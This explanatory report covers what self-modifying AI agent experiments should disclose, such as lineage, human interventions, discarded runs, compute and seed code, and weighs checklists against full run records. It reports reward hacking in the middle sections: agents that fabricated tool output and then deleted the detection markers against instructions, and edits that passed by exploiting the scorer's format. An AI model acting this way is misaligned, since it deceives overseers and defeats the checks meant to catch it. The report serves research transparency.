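# What self-modifying AI agent runs should disclose: intervention logs, run records and reporting standards

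## What a self-modifying agent run is and where people act in it

A self-modifying agent run is an experiment in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites its own code, prompts or tools and receives a score after each change. The headline result is two scores, one for the agent at the start and one for the best agent at the end. These scores don't show how much of the difference came from the agent and how much came from the people around it, luck or extra spending. This report covers what else researchers should publish about such a run.

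An agent in this sense consists of a language model and the ordinary code that gives the model its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Engineers call this code the harness, or the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improving agents by which part changes. Some methods retrain the model, which is slow but lasting, while others rewrite only the harness, which is faster and easier to undo. The runs discussed below rewrite the harness. This helps with disclosure because a harness is text, so a researcher can save every version and compare any two line by line.

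The idea is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from a team at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, replaces the proof with a test. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had an agent change its own code, ran the changed agent on programming tasks and used the scores to help choose which versions to build on.

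### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The run begins with a seed agent, the only agent in the run that people wrote. The DGM's seed has a single prompt and two tools. A Bash tool runs shell commands, and an editor can show a file, create one or replace its entire contents. Zhang and colleagues kept the seed simple so that any improvement would be easy to see.

Each iteration starts with the choice of a parent from the archive, the set of agent versions that the search keeps. (An agent version is one state of the agent's code, made from a parent by one modification.) At first the archive holds only the seed. Later the search draws parents at random, with a weight for each version that multiplies two factors:

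weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of test tasks that the version solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. With no children, a version that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets about 0.05. If the better version has nine children that can still edit code, its weight also falls to 0.05. The search therefore favors strong versions until it has used them a good deal, and weak ones never drop out entirely.

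Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, proposes what to change, according to the appendix on prompts in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The paper describes the parent as analysing its own logs and proposing its own next feature, which is loosely right. o1 receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the parent's attempted fix, the benchmark's hidden tests for that task and the results of those tests. It must return one general improvement, phrased like a feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub. People wrote the prompt for this step and included a fair amount of engineering advice: avoid endless loops, make tools work on any repository, and do not force the agent to use a particular tool. For one of the two benchmarks, they added notes on how to format tool definitions.

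The parent then receives the request as a coding task in which the repository is its own code. Running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), it makes the edit, which produces a new agent version.

Testing happens in stages because running 60 tasks from the more expensive benchmark costs about $350. The new version first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Only a version that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

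The last step is to admit or discard the new version. A version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores poorly, though a low score reduces its chances of becoming a parent later. The search discards the rest. On the more expensive benchmark, 51.3% of the generated versions (about 41 of 80) could edit code, so nearly half were discarded.

The loop ran for 80 iterations with one new version in each. On that benchmark this took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

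Zhang and colleagues report results on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent gets a real Python project and a GitHub issue to resolve, and hidden tests check whether its changes work. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which people had removed unsolvable tasks. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages, and most of the exercises require writing a single-file solution from scratch. The score rose from 20.0% for the seed to 50.0% for the best version on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

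OpenHands, a human-written system, was the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025. It solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model. The agent in the run therefore started well below what human engineers had built by then and ended about level with it.

### What the agent could change and what people fixed

In the DGM, "rewrites its own code" means only that an agent could edit its own repository, which held its prompts, its tools and the order in which it did things. The agent could not change the rule for choosing parents, the rule for admission to the archive, the test tasks, the model, or the proposal step, including o1 and its prompt.

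*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up project done mostly at Meta by an overlapping team, moved that last item into the program being modified. The program combines a task agent, which solves the problems, with a meta agent, which edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. There is no separate proposal model, and the first meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

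| Component | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and control flow of the agent | Agent can change | Agent can change |
| Procedure that proposes the next change | Fixed by people | Agent can change |
| Choice of parent | Fixed by people | Fixed, except in a side experiment |
| Test tasks and scoring | Fixed by people | Fixed by people |
| Underlying language model | Fixed by people | Fixed by people |
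| Number of iterations | Fixed by people | Fixed by people |

With this wider scope, meta agents wrote themselves a tracker for scores across versions and a memory file noting which changes had backfired. These runs lasted 100 iterations and covered two tasks at once, predicting whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. In the side experiment, agents that began with random parent selection replaced it with more structured rules. Their average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the rule that people had designed, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

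The same project also measured how much a human-written proposal step can contribute. With the prompt that people had written for coding, the DGM had a median score of 0.0 on paper review over five runs. After the researchers rewrote that step by hand for the new tasks, the median rose to 0.590. Hyperagents reached 0.710 without such tailoring, but its lead over the hand-tailored DGM was not statistically significant. The agent was "rewriting itself" in both DGM conditions, and the gain from 0.0 to 0.590 came from people's work on a part the agent could not edit.

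Every self-modifying run will have some boundary of this kind. The Hyperagents team kept the evaluator and the task data out of the agent's reach for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the score, and to keep runs comparable. A fixed boundary doesn't harm a result as long as readers know where it is.

### Where people can shape the result

People act on a run before it starts, while it goes on and after it ends.

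Before a run starts, people write the seed code and set the rules of the search. The DGM's rules include many small choices. Zhang and colleagues set the 40% threshold for further testing after looking at the noise in preliminary runs, and they picked the model for SWE-bench after preliminary testing. These steps are ordinary and sensible, but they mean that people had already watched the system work before the published run.

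The choice of model can matter more than all the changes an agent makes to itself. On Polyglot, 80 iterations of self-modification raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%, with the versions tested on OpenAI's o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues ran the unmodified seed agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), it scored 32.0%. The best version from the run scored 33.3% on the same Claude model.

During the run, people may repair and restart it, since a process that runs for two weeks on rented models will hit rate limits, crashed containers and full disks. A human intervention is any human action after the start that changes what the agent, the search or the scoring does next. An intervention log is a dated list of these actions, each with its author, reason and effect. Zhang and colleagues write that the DGM reached its score without human intervention, and also that they actively monitored the agents'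 performance and code changes. Both can be true, since watching a run does not alter it. But a restart after a crash might alter it, depending on what state the search resumed from, and people could determine that only from a record made at the time.

After the runs end, people choose which run to report and which version within it. The best of five runs is a different result from a single run, even if every number in both papers is accurate.

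### Five kinds of information

Because people can influence a run at these points, and because of how the loop itself works, a reader would want five kinds of information: the reported agent's lineage, the human interventions, the discarded runs and versions, the compute used per iteration, and the seed code. All five belong to the run record, which is the full set of files that document a run (code versions, logs, scores, prompts, costs and human actions). Each helps test some explanation of the gain other than "the agent got better at improving itself".

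The lineage is the chain of parents and modifications that leads from the seed to a given version. It helps to test whether the score rose for the reason claimed. One rival explanation is that the agent learned to defeat the scoring. This happened in a side experiment described in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a public summary of the project. Some agents had falsely claimed to have run a software tool and made up its output. The researchers scored agents on how rarely they did this, using markers in the logs to detect it. Some versions reached a perfect score by deleting the markers, against explicit instructions. The researchers caught this because they could trace each change through the recorded lineage.

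Lineage also helps show whether the changes built on each other or were only useful individually. Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which the seed agent, rather than its improved versions, made every edit. It still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so nineteen of the thirty points gained appeared without the self-referential part of the design. The remaining eleven are the evidence for that part, and they rest on a comparison between single runs. A lineage with a score for every version shows where the gains came and whether later edits used tools that earlier edits had added. The DGM's best SWE-bench version descends from two versions that scored worse than their own parents, at iterations 4 and 56, which a plot of the best score so far would hide.

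A record of human interventions helps readers check whether people steered a run. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could modify its own problem-solving rules, and for decades it was considered an early success of self-improvement. Ren and colleagues, following a 1987 critique by Schmidhuber, attribute much of that success to the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Modern runs are scored automatically, so they don't need a person to do this, but someone still can, and readers can't tell from the final score whether anyone did.

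When runs or versions are discarded, luck is another possible explanation for the reported gain. A discarded run is a whole run that somebody started and then left out of the reported results. Language models give varying answers, so a version's score on a few dozen tasks contains noise, and picking the best of many noisy scores tends to select one that is too high by chance. The Polyglot figures show what this can look like. The best version scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The seed, which nobody had selected for its score, got 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full set. Part of the best version's drop may come from edits that happened to suit those 50 tasks and not from chance, but either way the search's own figure overstated the gain, at 24 points against 16.5. Zhang and colleagues deserve credit for running the larger test and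 putting its result in their abstract. They also repeated the Polyglot run three times and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points on the search's tasks, so the result does not depend on one lucky run. The repeats don't correct for selection inside each run, since each one also reports its best version.

Compute per iteration matters because an agent can raise its score by using more compute. Several of the DGM's modifications have the agent attempt a task more than once and ask another model to pick the best answer, which improves the design but also uses more model calls per task. Zhang and colleagues note that the higher-scoring versions cost more to run than the seed, although some costly versions did worse than cheaper ones. Comparisons between systems have the same problem. The full DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and each of its two main controls cost about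 $10,000. Some of that gap is probably because the controls produced more versions that failed the first 10 tasks and so weren't tested on later ones. Working out how much requires costs broken down by iteration. The number of iterations doesn't measure compute, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for Hyperagents, because an iteration is one opportunity to produce a new agent, and evolved agents may use more or fewer model calls within it.

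Finally, the seed code can support the rival explanation in two ways. A strong seed may already contain the ability that the run later appears to produce, while a weak one leaves room for large gains that only recover what any competent engineer would have included at the start. The DGM's seed is on the weak side. Its editor could not show part of a file or replace a single passage, and the run's celebrated discoveries include an editor that shows selected lines and one that replaces a matching string. The seed agent in Hyperagents had both features from the beginning. It scored 0.0 on the paper-review task because its answers were not in the format that the scorer expected, which Hyperagents describes as an interface failure. A coin toss between accept and reject would get about half the papers right, so most of the gain from 0.0 to 0.710 comes from learning to format the answer correctly,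 and perhaps 0.2 of it reflects any judgement about papers.

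## The case for standard declarations: checklists and model cards

The easiest way to get these five kinds of information is to ask every author for them in the same words. A team can fill in a two-page form much faster than it can prepare two weeks of logs for publication. A reviewer with several papers to judge will read the form but probably won't read the source code of 80 agent versions. Fixed wording also lets readers compare papers. If every team has to state how many runs it started, a reader can line up the numbers from ten papers and easily spot a blank field.

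*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of reviewers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In 5,298 reviews, the reviewer said that code had been provided with the paper, but in only 2,255 of those had the reviewer looked at it. The paper also cites Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce the results of 255 papers. He succeeded with 63.5% overall, with 85% when the original authors helped and with 4% when they didn't respond. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but such a wide gap suggests that many failures came from facts the authors knew and hadn't written down.

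Medicine has a precedent in CONSORT, the standard reporting list for randomized trials. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2012 review which found that CONSORT made trial reports more complete. The list includes a diagram of how many participants entered a trial, dropped out and reached the analysis. A count of agent runs started, abandoned and reported would be similar.

### The reproducibility checklist of 2019

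Pineau and colleagues introduced a 17-item checklist at NeurIPS in 2019. Three items concern models and algorithms, including a link to the source code and its dependencies, and three concern theoretical claims. The other eleven cover figures and tables of experimental results, including the exact number of evaluation runs, an explanation of any excluded data, clearly defined error bars and a description of the computing infrastructure. Authors also had to give the range of hyperparameters (settings chosen before an experiment) they considered and their method for picking the best. They answered yes, no or not applicable on the submission form, and answered again for the final version of an accepted paper.

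Most answers were yes. Authors said they clearly described their method in 97% of submissions and clearly defined their measures in 87%. But they marked error bars as not applicable in 36%. Theory papers can't account for most of those, since only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject.

Reviewers could quickly check the checklist answer about whether code was provided. Authors claimed to have provided it for about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed the claim for 71.5% of those. The remaining claims were not necessarily false, since some reviewers may have missed a link. Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the checklist helped them evaluate the paper. That is a reasonable benefit from a form that takes so little effort, though the figure measures reviewers' opinions and not the quality of their decisions.

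Papers with more yes answers on the checklist tended to have higher acceptance rates, but this may be because better papers meet more of its items. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, but the code submission policy NeurIPS introduced that year is a likelier cause than the checklist. Pineau and colleagues write that they have no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of papers.

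### The current NeurIPS checklist

The NeurIPS checklist for 2026 has 16 questions. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and add a justification of one or two sentences. The organizers reject any paper that arrives without the checklist, reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and the final answers appear with the published paper. AISTATS, another machine-learning conference, also requires a checklist in its 2026 papers. The parts of the NeurIPS list that bear most on a self-modifying run are these:

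- On code, authors state whether they provide "open access to the data and code, with sufficient instructions" to reproduce the main results. The instructions should contain the exact command and environment.
- On compute, they state whether the paper gives "sufficient information on the computer resources", meaning the type of machine, the memory and the running time. The guidelines ask for the compute of each individual run and an estimate of the total.
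- On error bars, they state whether these are "suitably and correctly defined", or whether the paper has other information on statistical significance. They should name the source of variation that the bars capture.
- Failed experiments have no question of their own. A guideline under the compute question tells authors to disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper".

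No is often an acceptable answer. The NeurIPS guidelines accept "no because the code is proprietary", and the conference's code policy allows incomplete code if it depends on special hardware or paid-for software that is not itself the claimed contribution. A No with an explanation can also tell readers what exists, who holds it and why it isn't public. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a report on an experiment in which some NeurIPS papers were reviewed twice, includes a filled-in checklist. It answers No on code and data because the data identified people, names the few groups with access, and adds that both sets of reviews were public for the accepted papers.

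### How carefully authors answer

An earlier checklist for natural-language-processing (NLP) conferences had a weakness that most such forms share. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson et al., 2023) explains that authors had to indicate whether their papers included the listed information, but did not have to include it. The study covered 10,405 submissions and found that papers with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates, but also that some authors had given the same answer to every item.

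Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, had better material, because the NLP conference EMNLP published the completed checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. They analyzed 3,214 of them. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a No ran to ten words or fewer, or were blank. Word count is a crude measure of effort, since "we had no human participants" is five words long and complete. Their count of contradictions is sturdier. In 281 of 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%), authors answered No to a general question and then Yes to a follow-up that only makes sense after a Yes. (The abstract of the paper gives 6% for all checklists, which can't be right if the count is, since 281 papers are already 8.7% of the whole set.)

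Authors who answered No left their explanations short or blank least often on the questions about experiments. Those questions are the closest to a self-modifying run, so this supports the case for checklists here. Still, these authors apparently knew that the public would see their answers, and roughly one in six contradicted themselves on a 23-question form.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a NeurIPS experiment that year in which a language model compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements. In an adversarial test, the model gave higher ratings to rewritten explanations even though the manuscripts had not changed. A more basic limit is that such a tool checks only the text, so it can't detect a discarded run that appears in neither the paper nor the form.

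The best evidence that declarations are useful comes from a conference where they were checked by running the code. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) audited 36 papers at STAI-X 2026. For each experimental figure or table, the papers' authors filled in a row giving the command to run, the expected output and running time, the tolerance for differences, and whether the submitted code could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then checked all 133 results, and people reviewed the problems it flagged before passing them on. They raised 20 issues across ten papers, each referring to something an author had declared. Reviewers closed all 20 after author responses and further checks, although in some cases nobody verified a full reproduction.

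Dong and colleagues then repeated the first audit on those ten papers, three times with the completed forms and three times with blank ones. The agent judged that authors needed to act in 58.1% of assessments with the completed forms and 71.8% with the blank ones. The natural explanation is that the forms cleared up false alarms, such as a dataset that the authors couldn't legally share, but they may also have led the agent to drop justified complaints, and a count of complaints can't distinguish the two. In either case, the declarations mattered because they were specific enough to test. The agent could run the command an author had named and compare the result with the number the author had given.

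### Model cards and Evaluation Cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a short document to be released with a trained model. A model card describes the model, whereas a conference checklist describes a paper. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its intended readers want to know whether a model suits some purpose, so the finished model is the right thing to describe. Someone choosing a model for a hospital, for example, has little need to know how many earlier attempts failed.

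Similar forms followed for benchmarks, audits and individual evaluations, as did STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in AI developers' model reports. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, argue that people never widely adopted such documentation because it meant filling in another form. Their system fills in the documentation automatically by collecting and combining published information on benchmarks, models and test results, and it shows what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

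For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output length. For benchmarks that test agents, the fields for the evaluation plan and its limits were always empty. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outside party had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside parties' entries had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in, and the developers' entries had none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

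These figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. The software draws on leaderboards, converted test logs and community contributions, so it may count a setting as missing when it appears only in a paper's appendix. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card. Readers who rely on the public databases still face these gaps.

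For self-modifying runs, the most relevant choice Reuel and colleagues make is to exclude decisions made during the process, such as pilot runs and changes made partway through. They exclude these because such decisions rarely leave a trace in published material and requiring their disclosure would discourage people from taking part. They instead refer readers to linked documents such as preregistrations (plans that researchers file before an experiment), but the field for a preregistration link was empty throughout the corpus.

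### What the forms would reveal about a self-modifying run

| Information | Reproducibility checklist, 2019 | NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | No item | No question | Version and date of the finished model |
| Human interventions | No item | No question | No section |
| Discarded runs and versions | Number of evaluation runs; method for choosing hyperparameters | Whether the project used more compute than reported | No section |
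| Compute per iteration | Computing infrastructure | Compute per run and in total | No section |
| Seed code | Link to source code | Access to code, or a reason for withholding it | No section |

Suppose a team starts five runs and abandons three. One of the other two runs crashes, and someone restarts it from a state they picked by hand. The restarted run gets the higher score, and the team reports it. How would an honest author fill in the 2026 checklist?

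The author answers yes to the code question and links to a tidied-up repository. This is harmless for most papers, and the 2019 code policy explicitly accepted a reimplementation in place of the code that produced the results. In a self-modifying run, though, the seed agent is the baseline for the whole claim, and a tidier seed may score higher or lower than the one that started the run. The author also answers yes on error bars and gives a correctly labelled interval for the variation across test tasks. That interval covers luck in the choice of tasks but does not account for the choice between runs. On compute, the author gives the total for the reported run and adds that preliminary experiments used more, which would be true whether there was one abandoned run or thirty.

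All of this is truthful, but a reader still wouldn't learn that there were five runs or that a person chose the state from which the winning run resumed. They also wouldn't see how compute use changed as the agent evolved, because NeurIPS asks for compute per run, not per iteration. If NeurIPS added a question about interventions in its current format, a team without records could answer N/A, which authors may use when information is "Not Available".

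These forms fall short partly because they are designed to help another team get a similar result. Another team might repeat a self-modifying run, see a similar gain and still not know whether it came from the agent's skill at changing itself or from a weak seed. NeurIPS also asks authors, in the last of its 16 questions, to describe their use of language models where it is an important or unusual part of the method. That makes sense when people normally do the research, but for a self-modifying run the reader needs a declaration of what people did.

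### Adding questions

Defenders of checklists can reply that these are faults in the questions, and that questions are easy to add. Checklists have been extended before. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for NLP conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS list and two earlier NLP lists, and it now includes a question on AI assistants. It also asks whether a result is a single run, a mean or a maximum. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for its 2021 NLP conference, asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in any search over settings. If these two questions were adapted for self-modifying runs, the team in the example would have to disclose that it started five runs and reported the best.

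Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, required two checklists. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes one as an adaptation of the NeurIPS checklist and the other as a disclosure of the extent and nature of AI involvement throughout the research. The organizers rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete before review. The disclosure of AI involvement is closer to what reports on self-modifying runs should disclose, but an author could truthfully describe an experiment as mostly the agent's work without mentioning that a person repaired the scoring script during it.

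In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Ding and colleagues propose a checklist that ties each disclosure to the failure it would expose and to a minimum standard of evidence. The facts they looked for in each system include the points where people stepped in and the rule for selecting results, which directly cover two of the five kinds of information. Their coders agreed less often about result selection than about which files were available. This is a decent argument for including an explicit question about result selection, since readers evidently struggle to work out the answer from the paper.

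Incentives may distort the answers, however. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested how AI systems that review papers respond to statements about AI use. It reports no penalty for AI assistance, but some of the AI reviewers marked papers down for stating that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all of them did so for stating that AI had done all the work. These results may not carry over to self-modifying agents, because the study concerns AI as the researcher and not as the thing under study. If they do, a team with a truly unattended run would have a reason to play that down in front of AI reviewers. Teams also have a reason to emphasize autonomy, because a system that improves itself "without human intervention" is appealing.

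A longer checklist would help most with facts that a team already knows or can look up afterwards. The team can use its bills to count the runs it started, and it can publish the unmodified seed code. Human interventions are harder to report unless someone wrote each one down at the time, because nobody will remember every restart after a two-week run. Lineage doesn't fit in a short answer. A team could fill in one card per agent version, with fields for parent and cost, but a run like the DGM's would need 81 cards, which would in effect be a log. For lineage, interventions and compute per iteration, the most useful checklist question is therefore whether a record exists and where to find it.

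## The case for publishing the whole run record

Some researchers would rather publish a run's files than fill in a form about it. Even a long form covers only the questions someone thought of in advance, and a later reader may have others. A reader who has the code of every version, the model's output, the scores and the error messages can work out the answers to those too.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks with automatic scores, and kept full transcripts, including those of failed runs. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) later used METR's data on 24,008 of these runs to calculate how much had been spent on failures. Failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost and 59.2% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). It's hard to imagine a checklist that would have required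 METR to report that cost figure. Missing files also limited what the paper could study. Its test of whether new agents could learn from old failures left out two of the seven tasks, because one had no transcripts and the other had only a few, mostly of trivial attempts.

Code alone is a poor substitute for a run's files, which contain the evidence of what happened in that run. Running the code again produces a new run with different agents, and companies retire old models.

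### What the DGM team released

Zhang and colleagues put their code on GitHub and their logs in a public Google Drive folder. The repository contains:

- `coding_agent.py`, the main file of the seed agent, with separate folders for tools and prompts
- `DGM_outer.py`, the program that runs the search
- `swe_bench/` and `polyglot/`, the code for testing agents on the two benchmarks
- `initial/` and `initial_polyglot/`, the seed agent's logs and results on each benchmark
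- `analysis/` and `tests/`, which hold plotting scripts and software tests

This is a good release of the seed because readers get both the code and the logs behind its starting scores, and can check whether the two match. The setup instructions also give the exact version of the SWE-bench software to install. The repository had only five commits (saved sets of changes) at the time of writing, so its history shows little about how people developed the seed before the run.

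The repository's README describes the Drive folder as "all the foundation model output logs from the experiments shown in the paper". Read literally, this includes logs from the versions that the search discarded, since they were part of those experiments. It wouldn't include logs from the preliminary runs that Zhang and colleagues used to choose a model and set the 40% threshold for further testing.

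The README does not list a lineage file, a breakdown of costs by iteration or a record of human actions. A patient reader might rebuild the lineage from the logs, if the logs show which code each agent was editing, and might estimate the compute by counting tokens. The order of events could be harder to reconstruct, because Zhang and colleagues ran two iterations at once on SWE-bench and four at once on Polyglot. The versions available as parents at any point may therefore have depended on which tests had finished.

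The model's output is an incomplete record of human actions. After a restart, for example, it might show a gap or a repeated step, but not who restarted the run, why, or from what state.

### What HarnessX records

The Darwin Agent Team (2026), in *HarnessX*, describes a more deliberate record. In its system, one language model summarizes an agent's failures, plans changes to the harness, writes candidate edits and criticizes them. A fixed program then checks each candidate and rejects it if a previously solved task now fails. The software writes a directory for every run, with these main files:

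| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| `audit.jsonl` | Log of events, including checks and accepted changes |
| `journal.md` | A first-person memo for each round |
| `task_history.jsonl` | One line for each task in each round |
| `ship_outcomes.json` | One entry for each accepted edit |
| `rejected_candidates.jsonl` | Candidates that the system turned down |
| `candidates/` | A manifest for each edit, with the files changed, the evidence and the tasks it should help or might harm |
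| `applied/` | The configuration and code for each candidate |
| `verdicts/` and `decision.md` | The model's reasons for accepting or rejecting candidates |
| `regressions.md` | Tasks that got worse since the previous round |
| `trajectories/` | The raw record of each attempt at a task |

The team writes that a reader could reconstruct any decision in the paper from these files. That may be right, but the appendix only describes the directory's layout, which shows what the software saves. To check a reported gain, a reader would need to download the saved files from the run that produced it.

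One edit from the paper shows why the raw attempts matter. In round 10 of a run on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search, the system added a new way to fetch Wikipedia articles because the old tool had been returning empty pages. The score rose from 74.8% to 79.6%, or five more tasks out of 103, and the appendix that prints the edit's manifest presents this as the largest gain of the run. The paper's section on failures reports that the new tool fixed retrieval for most of the newly solved tasks, but that some had passed by exploiting regularities in the format that the scoring program accepted. This became visible in the traces a round later. An honest author filling in a form after round 10 would have reported only a sensible edit with a clear purpose and a higher score.

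The described directory records lineage well because it keeps the code and the reasons for each accepted edit. It also includes discarded versions, which most releases omit. But each directory describes a single run, so it has no place for discarded runs. *HarnessX* reports 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with three random seeds for each, and elsewhere refers to "all 19 runs". A list of every run started would show how these numbers relate.

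The paper gives compute totals, such as 143.7 million tokens for a 15-round run on GAIA. The layout has no file for the compute used in each round. Readers could perhaps count the tokens in the raw attempts, but those cover the agent solving the tasks and may not include the model that planned and wrote the edits.

The seed was a handcrafted harness that the team calls competent rather than minimal. The paper prints the harness's prompt for one benchmark and refers readers to the repository for the others.

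The software can require a person's approval before it accepts a risky edit, but the team states that it didn't use this feature in its experiments. That disclosure is useful, but it is only a statement in a paper and covers one kind of intervention. An approval might appear in the event log, which records each pass through the checks, but the layout has no file for recording when a person repairs the scoring program or restarts a round.

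### Keeping both sides of every edit

Publishing parts of the run record can take little extra work, as a simpler system shows. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a supervising model rewrites a workflow, the program that determines which tools an agent calls and in what order. The supervisor edits another program and not itself, so the process closely resembles a self-modifying run but isn't one. In each iteration, the supervisor receives the current code, a profile of its components, some failed tasks and the history of earlier iterations. The system keeps an edit only if accuracy rises on the training tasks, or stays level there and rises on a second set of tasks.

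To apply this rule, the program must already have the code from before and after the edit and the scores for both versions. If it saves these with the verdict, readers get the lineage and the discarded versions, and the run needs little more than extra disk space. Kumar and colleagues have published the framework's code and put the algorithm's details and artifacts in an appendix.

But such a record starts at the first iteration, and much of the human work came earlier. Over about six weeks, each coauthor implemented and optimized agents for one to three benchmarks. In one of the search's two modes, the seed is one of these hand-written workflows. The seed code would show the result of that work, but not how many versions people had tried or which tasks they had looked at along the way. The description of the search also includes no log of what people did while it ran.

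### How common full release is

The survey by Ding and colleagues gives the best available estimate, though it covers AI systems that do research, not self-modifying agents in particular. They searched for work published between 2023 and June 2026, added a few older or neighbouring systems for contrast, and screened 125 records. They included 35 works and coded 26 in detail, of which 24 were systems that could run. Twenty of those systems released code and nine released seeds or traces, which are the 83% and 38% given earlier. The 38% counts systems that released seeds but no traces, so the share that released traces may be lower. Excluding the five systems from neighbouring fields raises the 38% only slightly, to 42% (eight of 19).

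One person coded the full texts. A second coder checked ten systems from their abstracts alone and agreed on the released files 90% of the time. That agreement is surprisingly high, because Ding and colleagues also note that abstracts rarely mention released code, so it probably shouldn't add much confidence. They didn't test whether the released code ran. With only 24 systems, miscoding a few would change the percentages noticeably, but it wouldn't close the gap between 20 and nine.

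The survey also found that 21 of the 24 systems disclosed at least one point where people take part. This finding mostly concerns the design of the systems, because a paper qualifies by explaining, for instance, that a person chooses the topic or approves each step. A reader would learn where people were supposed to act, but not what they did in a particular run.

### Agent-native research artifacts

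Liu and colleagues think the research paper itself is the problem. Research branches, backtracks and runs into dead ends, but a paper presents it as a single story that leads from a question to a result. They call the loss of the failed branches the "Storytelling Tax". Papers also leave out practical details. Liu and colleagues found that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements experts had listed for reproducing them.

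The proposed alternative to the conventional paper is the Agent-Native Research Artifact, a folder that AI agents can search and run. It contains the claims and reasoning, the code with its settings, a graph of everything the researchers tried, and the raw results. Each claim links to the experiments and results behind it. Each dead end has its own entry in the graph, which records the original hypothesis, how it failed and what the researchers learned. People could still read a paper, which software would generate from the folder.

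Researchers are unlikely to fill in all of this by hand, so Liu and colleagues built a tool to do it. At the end of each working session with a coding agent, a language model picks out important events from the conversation, tool output and code changes. It labels each event by origin: the user's own, suggested by the AI, carried out by the AI, or revised by the user. An AI suggestion keeps that label until the user confirms it.

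Of all the formats described here, this comes closest to recording human actions. It would still miss some of them in a self-modifying run, because it relies on people working through the coding agent, and someone repairing an unattended run may instead open a terminal and edit a file. The tool also condenses what it finds, using a language model to select the events important enough to keep. The argument for publishing raw files, that they can help answer unforeseen questions, therefore applies to the original session logs too.

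Liu and colleagues tested the format in three ways. First, a language model answered 450 questions about research projects. Its accuracy was 93.7% using the artifacts and 72.4% using the papers and code. The gap was widest on 35 questions about failed attempts, where accuracy was 81.4% with the artifacts and 15.7% with the papers and code. That gap was almost guaranteed, because the papers and code didn't contain the failures.

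In the second test, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 papers. Their weighted success rate was 64.4% with the artifacts and 57.4% with the papers and code. The artifacts also drew on the experts' lists of requirements, which the agents given the papers and code didn't have, so the seven-point difference may come from that extra information rather than the format.

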